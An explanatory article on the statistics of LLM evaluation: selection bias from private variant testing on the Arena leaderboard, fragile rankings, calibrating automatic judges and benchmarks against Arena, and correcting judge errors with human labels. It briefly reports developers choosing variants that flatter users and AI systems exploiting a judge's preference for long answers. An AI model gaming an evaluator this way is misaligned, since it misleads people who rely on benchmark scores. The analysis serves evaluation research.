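Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, a method that can misidentify the developer. Developers could see how each variant scored and did not have to publish the results. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*,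 one developer tested 27 variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.

Cohere entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names to see how much two scores could differ by chance. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of +21/−22, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of +19/−23. Four other models ranked between them.

The two scores differ by 17 points, well within the margin of about 30 points for the difference. If the stated margins are at the 95 per cent level, each score has a standard uncertainty of about 10.8 points, and two scores for the same model should differ by 12 points on average. The experiment is a useful check on Arena because nobody there knew that the two entries were identical, and on this evidence its margins were about right.

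The harm comes from what a developer can do next. If it publishes 1069 and drops 1052, readers see a number that is likely to be too high, together with a margin that assumes nobody has selected it. For N identical entries with independent errors and a standard uncertainty of u,

expected best score = true score + c_N × u

where c_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With u at 10.8, noise alone raises the best of two by 6 points, the best of ten by about 17 and the best of 27 by about 22. In the September ranking, 17 points was more than the distance between first place and tenth.

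Real variants also differ in quality, so their scores vary more than they would from noise alone. Cohere entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The 38-point difference has a margin of error of about 34 points, so it is probably not all noise, but its true size is very uncertain.

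### How large is the advantage?

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing, but the figures in their paper are inconsistent. In the summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing more variants should never produce a smaller gain in the same simulation.

The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation behind a claimed 100-point gain drew scores from a normal distribution without using the Bradley–Terry model. The passage with the 50-point figure describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, which would address that objection. The 50-point figure is therefore better supported, but it is not clearly the final one, because the conference abstract gives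 no simulated gain.

Arena's own estimate is much lower. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing each gain by the matching c_N gives the spread in the entries' scores needed to produce it.

| Estimate | Entries tested | Gain in best score | Spread needed (standard deviation) |
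|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

Sampling noise alone produces a spread of about 5 points after 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate therefore applies when all the entries are equally good and each gets plenty of votes, and its technical note does describe simulating identical submissions. A spread of 27 points requires real differences between the variants. Two variants drawn from such a group would differ by about 30 points on average, so Cohere's 38-point gap is compatible with that spread, though one pair is very little evidence. A spread of 65 points seems implausibly large for finalists from a single company.

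Arena also argues that the advantage disappears as new people vote. This is true of the part due to noise. If a model was chosen for a lucky score after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the original error to a third, provided all votes count equally. An error of 17 points would shrink to about 6, and to less than 2 after 9,000 new votes.

New votes will confirm a variant's lead to the extent that Arena's voters really prefer it to the others. Arena considers this a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is true if the goal is to find the model Arena's voters prefer. Someone who reads the score as evidence of better behaviour has more reason to worry, because the developer may have picked the variant that writes longer answers or flatters users more. Meta's customised Llama 4 entry raised the same problem.

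### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Arena rejected several other claims in the audit. It said that open models had received 40.9 per cent of the data, not the 8.8 per cent reported in a draft. The draft figure covered only fully open-source models and excluded those, such as Llama, whose developers release the weights but not everything else. In the version discussed here, Singh and colleagues attribute 29.7 per cent to such open-weight models and 8.9 per cent to fully open-source ones. Together these make 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure, so little of this disagreement remains.

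Other disagreements are about fairness. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, since some developers may not have noticed a public policy.

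Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that had been tested anonymously and then released. This label is broader than the promised one because it applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested.

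Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena tests each one until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it first. It then shares the result privately and removes the model. An April 2026 version of the policy (Arena, 2026) also requires at least one public model in every battle, so two private variants are never compared directly.

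A reader can now see that a score is recent and may change, but not how many other variants the developer tried. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena also removes private battles from the data it releases, so outsiders cannot work out the number. Without that number, nobody can calculate c_N or correct the score for selection.

### How two votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model these scores rank first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted all the scores. The refit confirms every reversal they report, though the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model.

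Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In the deleted votes, the version that moved up to first had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, told The Decoder that such voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention" (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*).

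Upsets like these affect scores more than expected results do, because a vote moves a model's score roughly in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win. Even so, one such loss lowers the score of a model with 5,000 battles by only about a sixth of a point. Two votes could change the leader only because the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied.

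The number of votes varied widely across the other data that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Data | Who judged | Removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, text | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena, web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
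| Arena, search | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust than the public leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and better questions may explain this. But MT-bench covers only six models, and the leader may have been further ahead. The basketball result supports this simpler explanation, because nobody disputes who won a basketball game, yet 17 games out of more than 100,000 were enough to change the top team.

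Deleting the most influential votes is also a much harsher test than the random variation that a margin of error covers. A careful reader could therefore infer much of the result about GPT-4 from the overlapping margins, which already indicate that the two models were tied. But Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on those margins, and in some cases a model that was alone in first place lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes. This is a reason for benchmark builders not to let a calibration depend on the order of models with close scores.

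### Arena in 2026

Arena began as a university project and now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' votes. Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. The figure is current spending projected over a year, and customers have no commitment to keep paying. Investors had valued the company at $1.7 billion in January, according to The Decoder.

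Calibration laboratories also charge the people whose instruments they test, so payment alone doesn't discredit Arena's scores, and none of the evidence above shows that paying customers receive higher ones. Payment does make independent checks more valuable. Outsiders can refit the scores from the votes Arena releases, but they can't examine private tests that Arena leaves out of the released data.

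In June 2026 Arena also opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using session records rather than votes. These records include whether the user downloads the resulting file, shows disapproval or has to ask again. Such signals may better reflect whether the model did what the user wanted, but they need definitions too, and Arena revised two of them within two weeks.

Arena changed how it calculates two of its scores. One was steerability, which originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well and one that made none earned no credit. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. The other score measures how models recover from errors when typing commands to a computer. Since 12 October it has counted failures per command, and a language model now decides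 what counts as a failure. Many models changed position as a result, although the models themselves had stayed the same.

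## How automatic benchmarks are calibrated against the leaderboard

Arena-Hard, which members of the Arena team released in April 2024, shows in detail how builders compare an automatic preference benchmark with Arena. Running a model on it costs about $20. The models in the first comparison are now obsolete, but researchers still use a later version of the benchmark.

### From 200,000 prompts to one score

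Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with low averages, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical problems, and they are not typical of Arena, where only 17.9 per cent of prompts in a sample of 75,000 scored six or more.

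For each prompt, an LLM judge compares the new model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314. The judge (GPT-4-Turbo by default) first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. It judges every pair twice, with the positions swapped, because the order of the answers can bias LLM judges. This produces 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model, fitted to these verdicts with extra weight on clear wins, estimates each model's strength. This strength is converted into a win rate against the baseline, with margins of error estimated by bootstrapping. The baseline itself scores 50 by construction.

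In the first results, published in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024), the newest GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6, Claude 3 Opus 60.4 and Llama-2-70B 11.6. Most margins of error were three points or less, but they don't account for the choice of judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8 to 63.6 and Yi-34B's from 23.1 to 46.6. Any comparison with Arena therefore applies only to the judge used.

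### How the builders measured agreement

The builders compared Arena-Hard with Arena on 20 models, which form 190 pairs.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4 per cent of the pairs, slightly more than Arena (85.8 per cent). Separability is calculated without a reference, so a benchmark with narrow intervals could still score well if it ranked every model in the wrong order.

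Agreement with confidence adds the reference. A pair counts as +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order as Arena, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them. The score is the average over the pairs that Arena can separate. (The later paper describes an average over all pairs, but then no benchmark could exceed Arena's own 85.8 per cent, and the reported figures do.)

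Rank correlation ignores the margins and compares only the two orders. For n models without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's version is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's is usually lower on the same data and easier to interpret: 0.8 means that 90 per cent of pairs are in the same order.

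Spearman correlation and agreement with Arena can differ a lot. MT-bench had a correlation of 0.91 but an agreement of only 26.1 per cent, because its margins of error were too wide to separate most pairs of models. The two measures can also rank judges differently. Arena-Hard had a higher correlation with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge than with GPT-4-Turbo (0.952 against 0.932), but a lower agreement (84.8 against 90.9 per cent).

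### Why one project reports both 89.1 and 98.6 per cent

Li and colleagues reported 89.1 per cent agreement in April 2024 and a correlation of 98.6 per cent in the abstract of their later paper. The benchmark hardly changed in between, but they used different statistics and, more importantly, different versions of Arena's ranking as the reference.

| Arena ranking used as reference | Arena-Hard scores | Agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
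|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (April 2024) | Unadjusted | 89.1% | 0.941 | – |
| English prompts (later paper) | Unadjusted | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| Hard English prompts | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Unadjusted | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 |

The 98.6 per cent correlation in the last row was calculated after the builders removed the estimated effects of length and formatting from both the votes and the judge's verdicts. Arena-Hard and Arena ranked 19 of the 190 pairs of models in opposite orders in the second row, and 6 in the last.

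Comparing a benchmark of hard prompts with votes on hard prompts is reasonable, but the better figure of 98.6 per cent applies only to preferences on hard English prompts with style held constant. A research group that cites it in support of an unadjusted win rate is relying on the calibration of a different measure.

### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

The other common instrument, AlpacaEval, has 805 simpler instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. In the benchmark's original form, the win rate rose so strongly with answer length that GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9 per cent when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be detailed.

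*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent under the same two instructions. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement may be partly due to chance (p = 0.07). The paper calls Arena a "silver standard" and accepts that its voters may also reward superficial features.

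### What a rank correlation leaves out

A rank correlation doesn't provide a rule for converting benchmark scores to Arena points, or an uncertainty for the converted scores. Squaring every benchmark score would leave the correlation unchanged but require a different conversion rule.

A simple way to convert a benchmark score to Arena points would be to treat the judge's verdicts as Arena votes. A win rate w against the baseline would then mean a lead of 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)) points. Qwen1.5-72B scored 36.1 on Arena-Hard, which would put it 99 points behind the baseline, GPT-4-0314. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) puts the actual Arena gap at about 40 points. Arena-Hard seems to have made the gap about two and a half times as large, perhaps because hard prompts expose differences between models and clear wins count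 extra.

If the same factor held elsewhere, an improvement in win rate from 30 to 34 per cent would correspond to about 13 Arena points, rather than the 32 that the simple conversion gives. Arena voters would prefer the new model to the old one about 52 per cent of the time. One pair of models is far too little data to establish the factor, but a rank correlation gives no estimate of it at all.

The correlation also depends on which models the builders include. If a benchmark, once converted to Arena points, has random errors with standard deviation e, and the models' true scores have standard deviation s, the ordinary linear correlation between the two is

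r = s / √(s² + e²)

For errors of a given size, a benchmark's correlation with the leaderboard is higher when the models' scores are more spread out. With errors of 20 points, r is 0.98 if the scores have a standard deviation of 100, but 0.71 if the standard deviation is 20. Rank correlations behave similarly. Builders can therefore get a high correlation by including some very weak models, though this doesn't make the benchmark any better at comparing two strong ones. This may partly explain why length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on its builders' 38 models but only about 0.92 on the 20 that the Arena-Hard team used, though the team also used a different version of Arena's ranking.

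### Six research agents

Some correlations are calculated from very few models. DR-Arena tests deep research agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a report. A language model writes questions based on live web pages, marks two agents' answers against a checklist and asks harder questions until one agent clearly wins. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena's search leaderboard and calls the system a reliable alternative to human judgement.

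| Agent | Arena search score | DR-Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Search | 1201 | 1084 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-Grounding | 1142 | 1054 |
| o3-Search | 1139 | 1041 |
| Grok-4-Search | 1138 | 958 |
| Claude-Opus-4.1-Search | 1130 | 921 |
| Perplexity-Sonar-Pro-High | 1125 | 942 |

DR-Arena's ranking and Arena's differ only in the order of the last two agents. Each of these agents is one place off, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. With six agents, this is the highest possible value below 1. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of 0.56 to 0.99. The two rankings are very probably related, but the relation could be close or quite loose.

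The reference is also uncertain. Five of the six agents are within 17 Arena points of one another, so the best of the five should beat the worst only 52 per cent of the time. If each score had a margin of ±5, as was typical of leading models on the text leaderboard, Arena scores could not separate the second, third and fourth agents, or the last two. Some of the agreement between the two rankings may therefore be luck, and the single mismatch may not be an error in DR-Arena's ranking.

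The sizes of the score gaps on Arena and DR-Arena agree much less well. o3-Search and Grok-4-Search are one point apart on Arena and 83 apart on DR-Arena, while the top two are 59 apart on Arena and 30 on DR-Arena. The linear correlation is 0.74, close to the 0.70 of BrowseComp, an older benchmark that Gao, Zhao and colleagues compared on five agents. Better evidence for DR-Arena is that two experts who reviewed 30 of its matches largely agreed with the examiner's verdicts. Their agreement supports the way the examiner marks answers against its checklists, but it doesn't show how to convert a DR-Arena score into an Arena score.

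### The choice of baseline

A later paper, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker agreement with Arena. It ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's scores of 11 September 2025. At that level, about 74 per cent of pairs of models are in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for a random ranking. The average correlations for four other judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.51.

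The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.32. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, the comparison doesn't show which of them answered better, even if one answer is much better. A baseline near the middle of the ranking usually distinguishes more pairs of models.

However, a better baseline removes only some of the disagreement with Arena. When DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair of models directly, without a baseline, the correlation with Arena was still only 0.495, and using more prompts barely changed it. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than the baseline or sampling error. The judge's preferences may differ from the voters', or the prompts may differ too much from those behind Arena's text leaderboard.

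The older figure of 98.6 per cent and the newer 0.48 are not directly comparable. The first is a Spearman correlation and the second a Kendall correlation, but that explains only some of the gap, since the older paper's Kendall figures were between 0.80 and 0.94. The models also differed. The 2024 set included some very weak models, and its win rates ranged from 8.6 to 82.6 per cent, whereas the later set consisted of newer models that were probably closer in performance. The later study also used a version of the benchmark that adds creative writing, Arena scores from 17 months later, and openly available judges instead of GPT-4-Turbo. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The older figure does not show how well a different judge will rank newer models.

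Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it takes to detect a small difference between models. If the judge favours one of two models on 55 per cent of the prompts that distinguish them, a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because many prompts don't distinguish the models, the test needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, more than Arena-Hard 2.0 contains. For a new training method, they recommend comparing the new model directly with the one it is meant to improve on. This avoids the external baseline, though the result still depends on the judge.

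### Closely matched models

Research groups mostly use these benchmarks to compare similar models, such as two versions of one model trained in different ways. Gao, Liu and colleagues tested how well automatic rankings of such models match Arena's. They ranked 18 models with various judges, prompt sets and scoring methods, then calculated Kendall's correlation using only pairs of models whose Arena scores differed by less than a chosen limit. They excluded pairs that Arena could not separate, so uncertainty in the reference can't explain much of the result.

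As the limit fell, almost every combination did sharply worse. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation dropped by 25 points for pairs about 40 Arena points apart. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose by about 12.5 percentage points. A 40-point gap is not very small, since the stronger model should win about 56 per cent of votes, and the top ten models in Arena's September 2026 ranking were much closer together.

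The automatic judges that most often agree with people about individual answers don't always produce the best rankings of models. A likely reason is that random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of prompts, while a consistent preference for one model's style does not. A sample of human labels can be used to correct this bias, but only if the bias is the same for a new model as for the models in the sample.

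### What a proper calibration would publish

A benchmark's builders could publish a fitted curve that converts its scores to Arena scores. For a win rate w, a natural starting point is to fit Arena score as a linear function of the log-odds, log(w/(1 − w)), because log-odds are proportional to differences in Arena score under the Bradley–Terry model. The slope would show how much the benchmark stretches or compresses the gaps between models, and a plot of the models used for the fit would show whether a straight line is adequate.

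The calibration curve needs a stated range of validity. In the 2024 comparison, no model scored above 82.6 on Arena-Hard, so converting a score of 95 would be a guess. The statement of that range also has to include the judge, its instructions, the baseline and the kinds of model included in the comparison. A curve based on general chatbots may not hold for a model trained to score well with that judge.

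Users also need a prediction interval, which says where a new model's Arena score is likely to be. For a straight line fitted to n models, it is

R̂ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where R̂ is the predicted Arena score, s the typical scatter of the models around the line, x the new model's benchmark score, x̄ the average benchmark score of the calibration models, and t a factor that grows when n is small. For DR-Arena's six agents, s is about 21 Arena points and t is 2.78. A new agent with an average DR-Arena score of 1000 would get a predicted Arena score of 1146 ± 63. That interval contains all six of the original agents, from first place to last, despite the rank correlation of 0.94. With 30 agents and the same scatter it would still be about ±44, because more calibration models make the line more certain without making individual agents follow it more closely.

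*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) comes close to this kind of calibration with a method called conformal prediction. For each calibration model, the method divides the absolute difference between the judge-derived score and the Arena score by the standard uncertainty of the judge-derived score. A high percentile of these ratios then sets the width of the interval for a new model. The method doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed, but a 95 per cent interval requires at least 19 calibration models. The new model must also be exchangeable with the calibration models, meaning statistically indistinguishable from them. A model built with a new training method may not meet this condition. The interval is centred on the judge-derived score, so a consistent bias in the judge widens the interval instead of shifting it.

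A calibration needs an expiry date because Arena's voters, prompts and methods change. Builders should also recalibrate whenever they replace the judge or find that developers have learned to exploit it. AlpacaEval's original designers did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers because people in their data showed a similar preference. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

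## Correcting a judge with human labels, and when the correction transfers

A conversion curve needs many models, each with its own Arena score. A research group with a single new model can instead calibrate the judge on individual answers. People and the judge rate the same few hundred answers, and the group uses the judge's mistakes on those to correct the model's win rate on the rest. Labels are expensive, so the group will want to reuse the correction for its next model, but that is only safe if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models.

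### The judge's two error rates

Suppose the new model either wins or loses every comparison, with no ties. The group wants to know θ, the share of comparisons that the model wins according to people. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it reports a win when people do. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it reports a loss when people do.

The judge reports a win either because it recognises a real one or because it mistakes a loss for a win. Apart from sampling error, its win rate p is therefore

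p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − q0) + θJ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with people's. A real gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 10 × J points in the judge's readings. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

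A judge with q1 = 0.8 and q0 = 0.7 has J = 0.5. If people prefer a model in 70 per cent of comparisons, this judge gives it a win rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The correction gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.70, the true value.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the model being evaluated. The same judge would report a true rate of 40 per cent as 50 and a true rate of 90 per cent as 75, so it overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Using more prompts would not remove this bias.

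Benchmark builders more often report agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge matches people. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that agreement is a poor measure of bias. If a judge agrees with people 85 per cent of the time, as LLM judges did with experts on MT-bench, its errors could all go in one direction and shift a model's score by 15 points. If the errors went in opposite directions for two models, the judge could rank them wrongly unless their true scores differed by more than 30 points.

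Dorner and colleagues also show how an accurate judge can get a ranking badly wrong. They used GPT-4's answers, 84 per cent of which were right, as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then simulated a series of improved models by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones. Whenever an improved model got a question right that GPT-4 had got wrong, the key marked it as an error.

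### What the correction costs in precision

The group has to estimate q1 and q0 from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the standard uncertainty u of the corrected win rate as

u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of prompts the judge assesses, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled answers that people called wins and losses. The n term covers sampling error, the m0 and m1 terms come from the calibration, and dividing by J² enlarges all of them.

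Suppose the group runs the example judge on 1,000 prompts, and people label another 200 of the model's answers, 140 as wins and 60 as losses. The raw reading of 65 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about ±3 points, so the interval excludes the true value of 70. The corrected reading has a margin of ±13 points. With unlimited prompts the margin would still be ±11.6, because q1 and q0 would still be uncertain.

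Leaving out the calibration uncertainty makes the interval far too narrow. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score, using 4,961 Arena prompts, answers from five model configurations and a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5's ratings replaced human labels, so the experiment tested the statistical method, not the judge's agreement with people.

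| How the interval was calculated | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the calibration as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibration uncertainty estimated by leaving out part of the labels at a time | 70–89% |
| Bootstrap that repeats the calibration, with a bias correction | about 95% |

When GPT-5 had labelled only 5 per cent of the answers, more than half of total variance came from calibration. A paper that corrects its win rate but keeps the original error bar may therefore be almost as misleading as one that makes no correction.

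### When human labels alone are better

A group with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of wins among those labels. In the example, this gives a margin of ±6.4 points, about half the corrected judge's margin.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is the better choice. For a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses, with unlimited prompts and a large labelled sample, θ must lie within

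1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4J²))

No value of θ qualifies unless J is at least 0.71, which means the judge must be right about 85 per cent of the time. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time beats human labels alone when the true win rate is between 17 and 83 per cent.

They then estimated q1 and q0 for seven judges on Arena votes, using comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other models. None of the judges qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. Arena now ranks several models above Opus 4.6, and some of them may qualify. But voters disagree with one another, and a judge cannot predict the random part of a vote.

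Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They calibrated it on a tenth of the labelled pairs, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to detect an improvement in win rate from 30 to 34 per cent.

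### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's average error on the model under test:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on unlabelled answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on labelled answers

In the example, people call 140 of the 200 labelled answers wins and the judge calls 130 wins. The judge is 5 percentage points too low on average, so the group adds 5 points to its reading of 65 per cent.

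Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* that this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. A tuned version, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts to minimise the variance. If the verdicts carry no information, the weight falls to zero and only the human labels count.

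For the example judge, with 200 labels and unlimited prompts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±11.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±6.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.6 points |

Even the best method gains little here. Dorner and colleagues show that this is a general limit. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth

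1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.48, so 200 labels do the work of 260. To halve the number of labels, the group would need a correlation of 0.71.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the correlation cannot exceed this level if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many answers it assesses. Evaluators often face this situation with a new model, which may well be better than any available judge. In experiments on MMLU and MT-bench, savings rarely exceeded half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

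The saving in labels may be even smaller on Arena votes. Landesberg and Narayan found an average J of about 0.41 with GPT-4o-mini judging 9,999 Arena pairs. If wins and losses are about equally common and the judge is about equally accurate on both, ρ is close to J, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts would give the same precision as about 120 labels alone.

Those figures are for judges that report only a win or a loss. A judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 provides more information, and Landesberg and Narayan report intervals nine times narrower with continuous scores than with the Rogan–Gladen correction on the same Arena pairs. For a judge with a J of 0.41, tuned prediction-powered inference would narrow the interval only about 2.4 times, so most of the reported gain must come from the continuous scores or from details of the experiment. In their main experiment, they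 also report a fourteenfold cost saving compared with having GPT-5 label every answer, but labelling a small random sample would also have been much cheaper.

### Commutability

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an apparent advantage over prediction-powered inference when it is applied to a model with a different win rate. The judge's average error changes with the win rate, even if q1 and q0 stay the same. Suppose the example judge assesses a weaker model with a true win rate of 50 per cent. The judge's estimate is 55 per cent, and prediction-powered inference would add the 5 points learned from the stronger model, giving 60 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate, (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.50. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their correction stays unbiased when the two models differ in quality.

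A group could therefore label one model's answers, estimate q1 and q0 once, and correct the judge's results for every later model without further human labels. This assumes the judge is as likely to misjudge the later models' answers as the first model's.

Laboratory medicine calls this condition commutability. A reference material is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to ordinary samples with the same true value. Reference blood for measuring metals may not be commutable, because producers burst the cells, add metals and calcium, and freeze-dry the result to preserve it. The laboratories that assign its official values mostly digest the blood in acid before measuring it, while hospital laboratories usually just dilute it. If the processing affects the dilution method, that method will give different readings for the reference blood and a patient's blood with the same lead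 content. A laboratory that calibrates the method with the reference blood will then add an error to every patient's result.

Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability is a property of a material for a particular pair of measurement procedures. They compared acid digestion with two dilution methods, using three reference materials and 42 blood samples. For lead, the medium-concentration material was not commutable for one dilution method, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

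For an LLM judge, the two procedures are human labelling and labelling by the judge. The first model's labelled answers serve as the reference material, and the next model's answers correspond to the patient samples. The labelled answers are commutable if the judge has the same q1 and q0 on both models.

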